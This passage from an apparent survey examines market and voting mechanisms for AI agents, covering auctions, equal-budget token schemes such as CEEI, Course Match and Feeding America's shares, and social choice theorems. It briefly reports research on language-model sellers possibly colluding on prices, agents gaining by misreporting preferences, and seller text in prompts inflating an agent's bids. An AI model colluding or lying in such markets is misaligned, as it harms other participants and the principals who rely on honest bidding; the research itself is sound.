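*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, includes a theorem that standard truthful auctions, including VCG, fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on their prompts. A prompt is the text a model receives, including its instructions. Such an agent might value the same computing slot at 60 dollars when the prompt mentions "tonight's scans" and at 15 when it mentions "a batch job".

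The usual proof that honest bidding is best holds the clinic's valuation fixed at 60 and shows that no other bid does better than bidding 60. If the valuation is 60 under one wording and 15 under another, the proof doesn't apply, because there is no single honest bid to compare with the alternatives.

If the clinic itself has a fixed valuation of 60, the usual proof applies again, so 60 is still its best bid and a drifting agent cannot help the clinic by bidding anything else. The failure is then in how the agent represents the clinic, and the auction's incentives are intact.

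The mistake can still be expensive. With a bid of 15 in the auction for two slots, the clinic would lose its slot to the student and miss out on a gain of 40 dollars. The clinic can prevent this by choosing the bid itself and having ordinary software submit it.

A holidaymaker who wants to be "near the beach" has no figure for what that is worth, so the assistant has to turn the words into a valuation. Sensitivity to the prompt is a more serious problem here, especially if text from sellers enters the prompt. A hotel's flattering self-description could raise the assistant's bid without changing how much the user would enjoy the room.

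Guo proposes obviously strategy-proof mechanisms as an alternative to VCG. In these, a bidder can see that honesty is best without working out what the others might do. An auction with a rising price is the standard example, because a bidder only has to stay in while the price is below its valuation. Such a rule is easier to follow, but the agent still needs a stable valuation.

### Would first-price auctions work for AI agents?

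First-price auctions lose value when agents shade their bids by different amounts and the wrong one wins.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies how large this loss could be. In the paper's market, AI models bid for the right to answer a user's question. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the question and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. A model's valuation is its expected reward minus the cost of answering.

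Economists measure the loss by the price of anarchy, the share of the highest possible total value achieved in the worst equilibrium. Earlier theorems prove that this share is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, in any first-price auction for one item, and at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, if the bidders' valuations are independent.

Trivedi and colleagues show that close competition raises the guaranteed share of the possible value. Suppose the second-highest valuation is always at least half of the average top valuation. The winning bid cannot settle below that half, because the runner-up would outbid it, so at least 50% of the possible value is guaranteed. The general guarantee of 63% applies to the other 50%, which brings the total to about 82%.

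Competition is rarely so reliable. Suppose instead that several models reach 90% of the average top valuation, but only on 90% of questions. The guarantee stays at about 63% with two such models, but rises to about 74% with four and about 84% with 16.

The researchers then simulated the market with test results from 110 models on more than 30,000 questions. They estimated each model's chance of answering a question correctly from its results on the 16 most similar questions, and subtracted a cost that grew with the model's size. They sorted the questions into 20 groups. Each bidder knew its own valuation and the question's group, but had only statistical knowledge of its rivals.

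| How questions go to models | Share of possible value, all questions | Share in that method's worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The single best model answers everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| The best model for each group answers | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, unfavourable equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |

The auction did well even in its worst-served group because a specialist could outbid the usual leader on the questions that suited it. The new theorem's guarantees, 79.9% overall and 67.6% in the worst group, were conservative. These percentages are relative to the best that the available models could do for each group, so a group whose questions no model answers well could score 96% and still get poor answers.

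The market worked less well when the strongest model had no close rival. When one strong model faced three weak or specialised ones, the winner shaded its bid by 29.1% and the auction lost 5.1% of the possible value. Replacing one of the three with a second strong model cut the loss to 0.8%. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a platform could create such competition by entering its own model.

The researchers in this study calculated equilibrium bids by letting simulated bidders adjust to one another until their bids stopped changing. No language model chose a bid. The simulation shows that the rule would work well if agents bid as theory predicts, but real agents may not find those bids.

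An experiment at the payments company Visa suggests that AI agents often don't behave as the theory assumes. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models act as sellers in sealed-bid contests against three simple pricing programs. In each round, the seller chose a product and a price for each of 24 customers with hidden preferences, and each customer took the offer whose value to them most exceeded its price. As with shading, a higher price raises the profit on a sale but lowers the chance of making one.

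Even the best agent earned less than a third of what it could have earned with full knowledge of the customers and the rival offers. Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, won fewer contests than Gemini 3.1 Pro (67.8% against 77.9%) but made more profit overall because it made more per win ($2.39 against $1.83). Nine of the 21 model settings earned less than a standard learning algorithm whose only feedback was whether it had won or lost.

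GPT-5.4 also earned more when it reasoned more, making 266 dollars with reasoning switched off and 1,936 dollars at a high setting. Some of the models that learned fastest early on adapted worst when half the customers changed their preferences partway through. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had raised their win rates by 46 and 40 percentage points in the first 30 rounds, but after the change they lost an average of 19 points and did not recover. Each model competed against fixed programs, so the experiment does not show what prices would emerge if all the sellers were language models.

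### Markets with many buyers and sellers

In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. Stock exchanges work this way. The economist Vernon Smith found in 1962 that people trading like this soon approach the competitive price, even though none of them knows what it is. At that price, buyers want to buy exactly as many units as sellers want to sell.

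*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's experiment with AI agents. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had private price limits between $0.75 and $3.25, which implied a competitive equilibrium of six trades per round at $2.00. The researchers ran ten markets with each of three models. Each market had five rounds, with up to 300 turns per round shared among all the agents.

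| Traders, final round | Trades | Average price in dollars | Price dispersion | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | 2.03 | 3.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

Price dispersion measures how far prices spread around $2.00. Among people, it fell from 11.8% in the first round to 3.5% in the last. It fell clearly with only the smallest of the three AI models, GPT-5.4 mini.

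The main cause was that the agents bargained too slowly. Most improved the best standing offer by one cent at a time, and GPT-5.4 agents usually refused to trade until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Rounds ended before many worthwhile trades could happen. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have produced more trades, but note that a slow market loses value until it reaches the competitive price. They did not design their study to test whether small models generally trade better than large ones.

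GPT-5.4 agents also revealed their private limits. When one side of the market had made the first offer, almost every agent on the other side opened at its own limit. For example, a buyer willing to pay at most $2.50 would start by offering $2.50, although it could have started lower and raised its bid later.

### Should agents know each other's valuations?

The agents in Smith's market knew only their own limits. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, found that giving agents more information often prevents worthwhile trades.

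They tested ten models in a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. The six agents each submitted one price at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. In one version, agents knew how the buyers' valuations and the sellers' costs ranked. In another, they also knew the exact figures.

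Exact figures reduced the total gain for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, nine of the ten tested. Claude Opus 5.5 agents fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the possible gain, and xAI's Grok 4.7 agents fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. The drop was smaller for GPT-5.1, from 98.9% to 91.0%, and for Claude Sonnet 5, from 93.6% to 92.0%.

The agents still formed the right pairs, which for every model could have produced more than 99% of the possible gain. But once they knew the figures, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less. Exact figures would not have been enough for the clinic and the student to agree on a price either. Any price from 20 to 60 dollars would be an equilibrium if both named it, but they could know the valuations and still not know which price to name.

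The effect persisted when different models traded with each other. All six pairings of four models did worse with exact figures, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In a smaller test with four models, giving exact figures only to buyers reduced the sellers' share of the gain, and giving them only to sellers increased it. A principal whose valuation leaks to the other side can therefore expect a worse deal.

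Disclosure had mixed effects when two agents could talk and trade several kinds of goods. With two kinds, disclosing exact figures lowered the total gain from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but raised it from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. With ten kinds, where beneficial trades are harder to find, exact figures helped nine of the ten models. Longer conversations helped most models more when they began with little information, so talking could substitute for some disclosure.

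A mediator can use each side's exact valuations without showing them to the other side. Erdogan and colleagues had a third agent propose trades that maximised the total gain, and both sides could accept or reject them. The mediator came close to the maximum gain when it knew the exact valuations, although direct negotiation between the same models worked better with rankings alone. This favours giving valuations to a trusted operator and keeping them from rivals, as a sealed-bid auction does.

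The experiments used low reasoning effort and told agents to pursue only their own gain. Erdogan and colleagues also point out that their error estimates reflect differences between markets, not how much a model's answer might vary if it were given the same market again.

### Collusion between bidding agents

Trivedi and colleagues note that collusion is a particular danger in second-price auctions. Suppose the firm and the clinic want the single free slot, and the clinic agrees to stay out. The firm bids 90, pays the student's 20 instead of the clinic's 60, and can share the 40 dollars it saves. The clinic gains nothing by breaking the deal, because it would have to outbid 90 for a slot worth 60. In a first-price auction, the firm would have to lower its bid to just over 20 to save the same amount. The clinic would then be tempted to break the deal and win with a bid of 30, which makes such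 deals less stable.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, study whether AI sellers collude. According to Struski and colleagues, the study treats both prices above the competitive level and sellers lowering their asks one cent at a time while trading stalls as evidence of collusion. Fish and colleagues reported collusion in separate pricing experiments, where changes to the prompt affected the result.

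Economists treat high prices as a sign of collusion because competing traders should bring them down. Struski and colleagues question this evidence because AI agents may fail to bring prices down even without colluding. In the researchers' own markets, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents traded at an average of 2.18 to 2.26 dollars from the second round on, above the competitive price of 2.00, and both buyers and sellers normally moved in one-cent steps.

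The disclosure experiment strengthens this objection. Seller agents asked for more once they knew the exact figures, whichever model they ran on. Yet each agent submitted one price at the same time as the others, without seeing their offers. The sellers had no opportunity to coordinate, so high asking prices alone cannot prove collusion.

The objection is weaker against experiments that compare the same agents with and without a private way to communicate. Any tendency the agents have to price too high is present in both conditions, so a further rise in prices when the agents can communicate privately is much better evidence of collusion.

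## Can every principal's agent be given equal buying power?

An auction in dollars favours richer principals. Giving each agent an equal budget of tokens, a virtual currency that agents can spend only inside the mechanism, would remove that advantage. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin worked out the idea of equal budgets in 1981 to explain what it would mean for a society to divide its resources equally.

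### Dworkin's auction

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes Dworkin's thought experiment, in which shipwreck survivors reach an uninhabited island with plenty of natural resources and want to divide them fairly. Dworkin requires the division to be envy-free, meaning that no survivor would prefer another's bundle to their own. He calls this condition the envy test.

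It is possible to pass the test and still divide the island badly. If all the survivors get identical strips of beach and field, nobody can prefer another's bundle, but the keen fisher has a field to weed and the farmer has a useless beach. Dworkin therefore adds an auction:

1. An auctioneer gives every survivor the same number of tokens, divides the resources into lots and proposes a price for each.
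2. The survivors name the lots they would buy at those prices without overspending.
3. If a lot has several would-be buyers or none, the auctioneer changes the prices and asks again.
4. The auction ends when every lot has exactly one buyer.

The result passes the envy test because everyone had the same number of tokens and faced the same prices, so anyone who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bought it.

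Equal shares can look unequal. *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, gives the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming, which are equal shares if other people would bid as much for one as for the other. People with popular tastes get less for their tokens, and Dworkin thinks they should, because others who want what they take can no longer have it.

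### Insurance against bad luck

The survivors' shares would become unequal by the first harvest. Dworkin distinguishes option luck, which results from a gamble someone chose to take, from brute luck, which does not. A survivor who plants a risky crop and loses it has no claim on the others, but one who was born blind does, and cannot buy insurance against blindness because it has already happened.

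Dworkin's answer is to work out what insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk. Suppose 100 survivors know that five of them will be blind, but not which five. If the average survivor would pay 15 tokens for cover, taxing everyone 15 tokens raises 1,500, enough to give each blind survivor 300. Dworkin proposes a similar scheme for people whose talents earn them little.

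Williams and Otsuka, in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, debate whether this is enough. Otsuka objects that a blind survivor with 300 extra tokens may still prefer a sighted survivor's situation, so the envy test fails. Dworkin replied that equality requires people to face the same risks, not to end up equally well off. Removing all envy could mean impoverishing everyone, which no one would choose in advance. Williams defends this reply but grants that a world with a cheap cure for a dreadful illness may be more just in some other sense than a world without one.

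The economist John Roemer showed that no scheme within Dworkin's framework can satisfy four modest requirements at once: the scheme should leave no way to make everyone better off, extra resources should not make anyone worse off, people with the same preferences and abilities should get the same, and the scheme should not harm those it is supposed to help. This is a problem for the insurance scheme, but the auction can be used without insurance.

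### The proposal for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose a market in which agents would start with equal budgets and bid for resources such as computing power, proprietary data sets, priority slots and specialised tools. An agent would need its user's permission to bid, and perhaps further approval for a high bid. The operator would issue new credits from time to time so that the allocation could follow changing priorities. The envy test would count each user's unspent credits as well as their resources.

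Tomašev and colleagues leave the exact allocation rule open, but economists have a formal version of Dworkin's auction called competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI). Every agent has the same budget, and prices must be such that each agent gets the bundle it likes best among those it can afford, and the agents together want exactly what is available. In *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen call CEEI a classic way to divide goods among agents with equal claims, and credit it to Foley in 1967 and Varian in 1974.

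Suppose an operator has 10 computing hours and 10 data queries to share between two agents. Agent A values an hour at 2 and a query at 1, while Agent B values each at 1. The table shows what happens when they split 600 tokens equally, and when A has three times as many as B.

| | Equal budgets | A has three times B's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of A and B | 300 and 300 | 450 and 150 |
| Price of an hour | 30 | 40 |
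| Price of a query | 30 | 20 |
| A's share | 10 hours | 10 hours and 2.5 queries |
| B's share | 10 queries | 7.5 queries |
| A's value for its own share | 20 | 22.5 |
| B's value for its own share | 10 | 7.5 |
| B's value for A's share | 10 | 12.5 |

With equal budgets, both goods cost 30 tokens. A spends its whole budget on hours, which it values twice as much as queries. B values both goods equally and takes the queries. Neither agent envies the other, because A values its ten hours at 20 and B's queries at 10, while B values both shares at 10.

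If A spent all 450 of its tokens on hours, it would pay 45 for each one. But B's 150 tokens would then bring the price of a query to only 15, and A would get more value per token from queries. A therefore buys some queries too, until an hour costs exactly twice as much as a query. B ends up with 7.5 queries and would prefer A's share, which it values at 12.5.

Giving each agent five hours and five queries would also have avoided envy. B would still have got a value of 10, but A would have got 15 instead of 20.

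### Why equal budgets maximise a product

Choosing the allocation with the highest product of A's value and B's value gives the same result as equal budgets. That allocation has a product of 20 × 10 = 200, compared with 15 × 10 = 150 for splitting both goods in half and 30 × 0 = 0 for giving everything to A. Maximizing the sum of the values would not determine who gets the queries, because the sum is 30 whether A or B gets them.

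The two calculations agree because of how small transfers affect the product. Moving a little of a good from one agent to another raises the product if the receiver's value grows by a larger percentage than the giver's shrinks. When the product is as high as possible, no such transfer remains, so every unit is with an agent whose value it raises by the largest percentage. Each hour provides 10% of A's value of 20, while a query would add 5%. For B, an hour or a query is worth 10% of B's value of 10.

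Now set the price of each good at the largest of these percentages of a budget. Both goods then cost 10% of 300 tokens, or 30 tokens. The units an agent receives add up to 100% of its value, so they cost exactly its whole budget, and no other purchase would give it more value for its tokens. This argument assumes that goods are divisible and that each further unit is worth as much as the last. When A has three times B's budget, A's value is counted three times in the product, as A × A × A × B, and the allocation with the highest product gives A the extra 2.5 queries.

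An agent gains nothing by exaggerating all its values by the same factor. If A doubled both its figures, every product would double and the same allocation would still have the largest product. But an agent can gain by exaggerating some values more than others. If B claimed that an hour was worth 1.9 times as much to it as a query, the price of an hour would rise to about 39 tokens and that of a query would fall to about 21. B would get all the queries and about 2.4 hours as well. CEEI is therefore not strategy-proof when there are only two agents. With thousands of agents, one agent's report hardly changes the prices, so it has little to gain by exaggerating.

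### Goods that cannot be divided

Hotel rooms and appointments can't be divided. Suppose two agents have 300 tokens each and want the same appointment. At any price up to 300, both have enough to buy it, and at any higher price neither does, so no price leaves exactly one buyer. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* (2025) points out that with one indivisible good and two agents, there may be no envy-free outcome.

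*The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2008) solves this by making the budgets slightly unequal. If one agent has 301 tokens and the other has 300, only the first can buy the slot at a price of 301. If the extra token is assigned at random, this is equivalent to a lottery when there is a single item, but it does more when agents need bundles. In Budish's example, two people may each take two of four objects: a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. Prices of 301, 290, 10 and 0 tokens, respectively, would work. The person with 301 tokens buys the big diamond and takes the ugly rock for free, and the other buys the small diamond and the pretty rock.

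The second person may still envy the first, but only because of the big diamond. Budish proves that under his method, any envy would end if some one object were removed from the envied bundle. If one person instead chose both objects before the other chose any, the first to choose would take both diamonds.

In exchange, the method allows small mismatches between supply and demand. If each student takes up to k of the M courses on offer, the total mismatch (the square root of the sum of each course's squared error) is at most √(kM/2). At Harvard Business School, with five courses per student and 50 on offer, the limit is about 11. That could mean 11 seats too many in one course or three in each of 13 courses, out of about 4,500 seats. The limit does not grow with the number of students. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (2024) also keeps the error in each course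 small. In its simulations, no course exceeded its capacity by more than k − 1 seats.

The method is also only approximately strategy-proof, though the approximation improves as the market grows. Earlier theorems showed that, without money, the only efficient and fully strategy-proof rules for allocating bundles are dictatorships, in which people take turns choosing their whole bundle.

### Course places at business schools

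Many universities gave students equal budgets of points long before Budish's method, but Budish found that they all wrongly treated leftover points as if they had value. In Budish's example, Alice has 1,000 points and bids 700, 200, 50 and 50 for four courses, according to how much she values each. The lowest winning bids are 900, 250, 100 and 75. Alice gets none of the courses, although her 1,000 points would have bought the first and the third at those prices. An AI agent that bids honestly in such a system could leave its user with expired tokens. Likewise, the envy test that Tomašev and colleagues propose should count unspent currency only if users can still spend it later.

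The Wharton School used an eight-round points auction to allocate courses, and students had to guess how their classmates would bid. Clear Admit's *New Computerized Matching Process Replaces Course Auctions at UPenn's Wharton School*, citing the Financial Times, reports that some students, especially former financial traders, did very well while others got inferior schedules.

*Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the replacement, which serves about 1,700 students choosing from up to 350 courses each semester. Students now report their preferences instead of bidding, and a computer searches for prices and buys each student the best schedule their budget allows. Extra stages bring every course within its capacity. Surveys before and after the change showed large gains in students' satisfaction and perceived fairness.

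The system depends on students describing their preferences well. Budish and Kessler (2017), in *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?*, ran an experiment before Wharton adopted the system and found that people reported "accurately enough" for it to improve efficiency and fairness, although their mistakes did real harm. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) says that reporting is still a heavy burden on students, and that there is no public version of the software and no large-scale data for evaluating it.

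AI agents could take over the reporting, but they could also look for lies that would get a better allocation. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, used a much faster version of the method to search real course data for such lies. They found few or none at two of three schools, but at the third they found a simple one that they had failed to predict in over a year of studying the method.

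The weakness was in a rule that no student may envy another who ranks lower in a random order. A student can appear to envy a lower-ranked student's schedule by pretending to dislike a course with spare seats, which they are sure to get anyway. The computer then has to adjust budgets until the apparent envy is gone. The researchers now ignore courses with spare seats when they check for envy, which greatly reduced the scope for manipulation in their tests. Their search for manipulations was simpler than what a clever student might try, but it used more information than any one student has. Two of the researchers are founding directors of the company that sells the software.

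### Food banks that bid with shares

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. Until 2005, it offered each truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue, and that food bank had four to six hours to accept. The queue gave every region about the same amount of food per poor person, but it didn't account for what each food bank already had. For example, the Idaho food bank was offered potatoes when its warehouse was full of them.

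In *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, Prendergast (2017) describes the system he helped design to replace the queue. Food banks bid for truckloads with a virtual currency called shares. Their budgets are proportional to need, estimated mainly from the number of poor people in each area, so buying power is roughly equal per poor person rather than per food bank. Sealed-bid auctions take place twice a day, and the highest bidder pays its own bid. Prendergast argued for charging the second-highest bid, but the rest of the design committee preferred a rule that everyone could understand at once. Every night, Feeding America redistributes the day's spent shares to all food banks in proportion to need.

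The prices revealed preferences that headquarters had not known about. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce. Food banks with good local donors bought small amounts of cereal and pasta, while those without bought large amounts of cheaper food. Some of the better-supplied food banks never spent all their shares, which lowered prices for the rest. Prendergast estimates that the poorly supplied ones received 66% more of the cheaper foods and 10% more of the expensive ones than under the queue, while the well-supplied ones received less of both. The estimate compares actual purchases from 2005 to 2011 with the equal mix that the queue would have provided.

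The supply of food also grew, by over 50 million pounds in the first year. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) puts the increase at roughly 100 million pounds around the time of the change. The part of the increase most clearly due to the new rules is the food that food banks put up for auction from their own stocks in return for shares, about 12 million pounds a year.

The committee had worried most about small food banks, so it let them borrow shares, bid jointly for a truckload or hand their bidding to Feeding America's staff. About 11% of winning bids from 2008 to 2011 used borrowed shares. No food bank handed over its bidding except to cover a director's holiday, and none ever appealed to the fairness committee. The Week's *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?* reports that 97% of food banks won at least one load within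 half a year. John Arnold, a director on the design committee, opposed the idea at first, saying "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," but he became one of the system's keenest users. According to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025), the auctions still run twice a day.

Prendergast thinks the system worked because over a million pounds of food arrive every day and the same food banks take part year after year. A food bank that finds nothing useful today can save its shares for tomorrow. Agents that need computing time every night are in a similar position, but an agent that books one family holiday a year would have no reason to save its tokens unless they also covered other kinds of goods.

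### Tokens for those who give way

Karma schemes apply the same idea to people who keep competing for one resource, such as road space. Everyone starts with the same number of tokens, called karma, and bids some of them each time. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) gives the basic rule:

new balance = old balance − payment + share of everyone's payments

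The operator keeps nothing, so the average balance never changes.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with two cars that meet on the road, each with 9 tokens. The car in a hurry bids 6, the other bids 2, and the higher bidder goes first. If the winner pays its bid and the operator divides those 6 tokens equally among three cars, including these two, the winner ends up with 5 tokens and the car that gave way has 11. That car is now more likely to win when it is in a hurry.

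Users can gain from karma without paying any money. Suppose assistants A and B want the same slot every day. It is worth 10 to A's user and 1 to B's on odd days, and the reverse on even days. A coin toss would give an average value of 5.5 a day. With karma, A outbids B on odd days and B outbids A on even days, so the slot always goes to the user who values it at 10, and the tokens pass back and forth. The holiday assistant that gave up a room for virtual currency made the same kind of exchange.

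Choosing a bid is harder with karma than in a second-price auction. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) notes that karma has no value of its own, which makes behaviour difficult to predict. A token is worth only what it can win later, so an agent has to forecast its user's future needs and other agents' bids. Tomašev and colleagues describe early studies of such schemes as promising, provided that agents can judge how much a concession now will help or hurt them later.

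### Can equal tokens stay equal in practice?

Tomašev and colleagues concede that a skilled agent can get more out of the same tokens. The former traders at Wharton did this with their points. Course Match reduces the advantage by doing the buying itself, so students need no bidding strategy. Feeding America uses sealed bids partly because large food banks could otherwise assign someone to outbid the small ones at the last minute.

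These remedies deal with skill at bidding, but an agent can also be better at describing what its user wants or at using what it wins. If A's agent gets twice as much done in an hour as B's, equal shares of computing time will still produce unequal results. Dworkin would treat this like a difference in talent and compensate B through insurance. The operator would then have to estimate how much insurance people would have bought against having a weak agent.

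Users can also sell their tokens for real money. Suppose B's user sells 150 of their 300 tokens to A's user for dollars. The budgets are then 450 and 150, and A gets 2.5 of B's queries. Both users may be happy with the deal, just as the student could be happy to sell a slot to the clinic. But if many users trade like this, computing time and data go to the wealthy again.

Feeding America forbids food banks to exchange shares for money, and karma is not tradable either. Such bans don't stop people from selling what they have won. Budish mentions universities that punished students for selling course places for real money. An operator can prevent resale of computing time by tying each slot to one user, but a data set is harder to control because the buyer can copy it. Tomašev and colleagues would allow some exchange with ordinary money, so their proposal depends on how well people supervise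 it.

Equal budgets can be unfair when needs differ. In a karma scheme, a clinic with urgent scans every night would soon run out of tokens, while a student with one deadline a month would have more than they could use. Feeding America sets budgets according to need, which it can do because it estimates need from poverty figures that a food bank cannot inflate. Wharton's students agreed that second-years should get 5,000 points and first-years 4,000. An operator with many kinds of users has no such simple measure. If it relied on agents' reports of their users' needs, every agent would have a reason to exaggerate.

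Whoever sets equal budgets must also decide who counts as one user. A clinic with a thousand patients arguably deserves more than one person's budget, but if its departments could each register separately, a trading firm's departments could too. Equal budgets also create an especially strong incentive to invent false identities, because each one receives a full budget. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving the starting currency only to people who can prove that they are unique human beings, for instance through an iris scan or by having already verified people vouch for them. That would stop one person from claiming ten budgets, but it would not settle what an organisation should get or how to include people who have no agent.

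Saving tokens can distort prices, though it often hurts the saver most. Suppose A and B each receive 300 new tokens a day, and A saves all its tokens for two days while B buys everything. On the third day, A has 900 tokens to B's 300 and takes all ten hours and 2.5 queries. B envies A that day, but not over the three days, in which B has had far more. Dworkin applies the envy test this way, to what people have over time. Saving does more damage when many agents spend their savings at once and drive up prices for someone with an urgent need. Feeding America stops giving shares to any food bank that has accumulated 200,000.

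The number of tokens also matters. If the operator gave A and B 600 tokens each instead of 300, both prices would double and the allocation would stay the same, but previously saved tokens would buy only half as much. Feeding America therefore increases the supply of shares in line with the pounds of food it has to distribute, so that food banks can use past prices as a guide. The committee also considered adjusting for food quality but found this too complicated, so prices can still shift in a year with more produce and less cereal.

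## How can preferences be combined when all must live with one outcome?

Auctions and equal budgets work when each agent can take away a different share, but some decisions have a single outcome for everybody. Friends travelling together need one destination, and a company's departments may have to sign one report. Ghoroghi describes buildings as a place where agents from different vendors act for different people, while the occupants "must live with the collective result". A vote is the obvious way to settle such a decision.

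### When majorities go in circles

Suppose three friends, Dora, Emil and Farah, are planning a holiday together, and each has an agent that ranks three destinations.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Beach | City | Mountains |
| Emil | City | Mountains | Beach |
| Farah | Mountains | Beach | City |

Three friends must choose one destination for a trip. Dora and Farah prefer the beach to the city, Dora and Emil prefer the city to the mountains, and Emil and Farah prefer the mountains to the beach. Whichever destination they pick, two of them would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

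The agents could vote on two destinations and then put the winner against the third, but the order of the votes would determine the result. If they start with the beach and the city, the beach wins and then loses to the mountains. If they start with the city and the mountains, the final winner is the beach, and if they start with the mountains and the beach, it is the city. An agent that chooses the order can therefore get whichever destination its user wants, even if everyone votes honestly.

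Other voting rules always produce a ranking, but they can pick different winners. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
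| Instant runoff | Eliminate the option with the fewest first places, then count again | A, which beats B by 12 to 11 after C drops out |
| Ranked pairs | Compare options in pairs and break a cycle at its narrowest majority | B, because the rule drops A's 12–11 win over B |

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could avoid such trouble. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into one group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard form:

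1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two against each other.
5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

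Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for a finite group of people meets all five conditions. Majority votes on pairs of options fail the second condition, as the holiday example shows, and the Borda count fails the fourth.

The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others reply that we shouldn't insist on all five conditions, and they usually propose relaxing the fourth. Gerry Mackie points out that in the 2000 US presidential election, this condition would forbid a voting rule to consider how voters ranked Ralph Nader when comparing George W. Bush with Al Gore, even though Nader was on the ballot. Iain McLean defends the condition because rules without it are easy to manipulate. Conitzer and colleagues favor relaxing it because the alternatives give some people a veto or complete control.

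### Why some voters gain by lying

Arrow's theorem would hold even if every agent were honest. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a second theorem, which is about honesty. It covers voting rules that use no chance, always name one winner, accept every possible ranking and have at least three possible winners. If such a rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

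Under the Borda count, an agent can get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking. Suppose three agents rank four hotels, with four points for first place down to one for last. The first agent's ranking is ABCD and the other two have BACD, so B wins by 11 points to A's 10. If the first agent falsely puts B last, B drops to 9 points and A wins. When critics raised this problem, Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly answered that his scheme was for honest people. The example also shows that the Borda count breaks Arrow's fourth condition, because the winner changes from B to A even though all three agents still rank A and B in the same order as before.

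Designers cannot rely on that answer for AI agents, because agents in Hoshino and colleagues' experiment often found ways to gain by lying under the Boston mechanism. But the theorem proves only that an agent can gain by lying for some combination of preferences. It does not show how likely an agent is to face such a combination, or to know enough about the other votes to exploit it.

Neither theorem applies to a majority vote between only two options. But someone has to choose those options, and that person gains the power the agenda-setter had in the holiday example.

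### Ways around the theorems, and what they cost

Some decisions concern a single quantity, such as a temperature. People's preferences are then often single-peaked, meaning each person has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority preferences never form a cycle, and the median of the voters' favour values beats every other value in a majority vote.

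Suppose three residents who share a heating system want 18, 20 and 23 degrees. If the building uses the middle value, 20, the resident who wants 23 gains nothing by claiming to want 31, because the middle value doesn't change. If the building used the average instead, the same lie would raise the temperature from 20.3 degrees to 23. With an even number of residents, the operator can add a fixed "phantom" vote, such as the building's usual setting, so that there is a single middle value.

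This works only if everyone's preferences fit the same line. In the holiday example they cannot, because each of the three destinations is somebody's last choice, and the middle option on a line is never anyone's last choice. Cycles can also return when a vote covers two quantities at once, such as the temperature and the heating bill. Choosing the middle vote also ignores how much each person has at stake, so a resident who needs 23 degrees for medical reasons has no more influence than one who mildly prefers it.

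Scores can express how much is at stake. Suppose the three friends' agents score each destination from 0 to 10.

| | Beach | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Emil | 0 | 10 | 4 |
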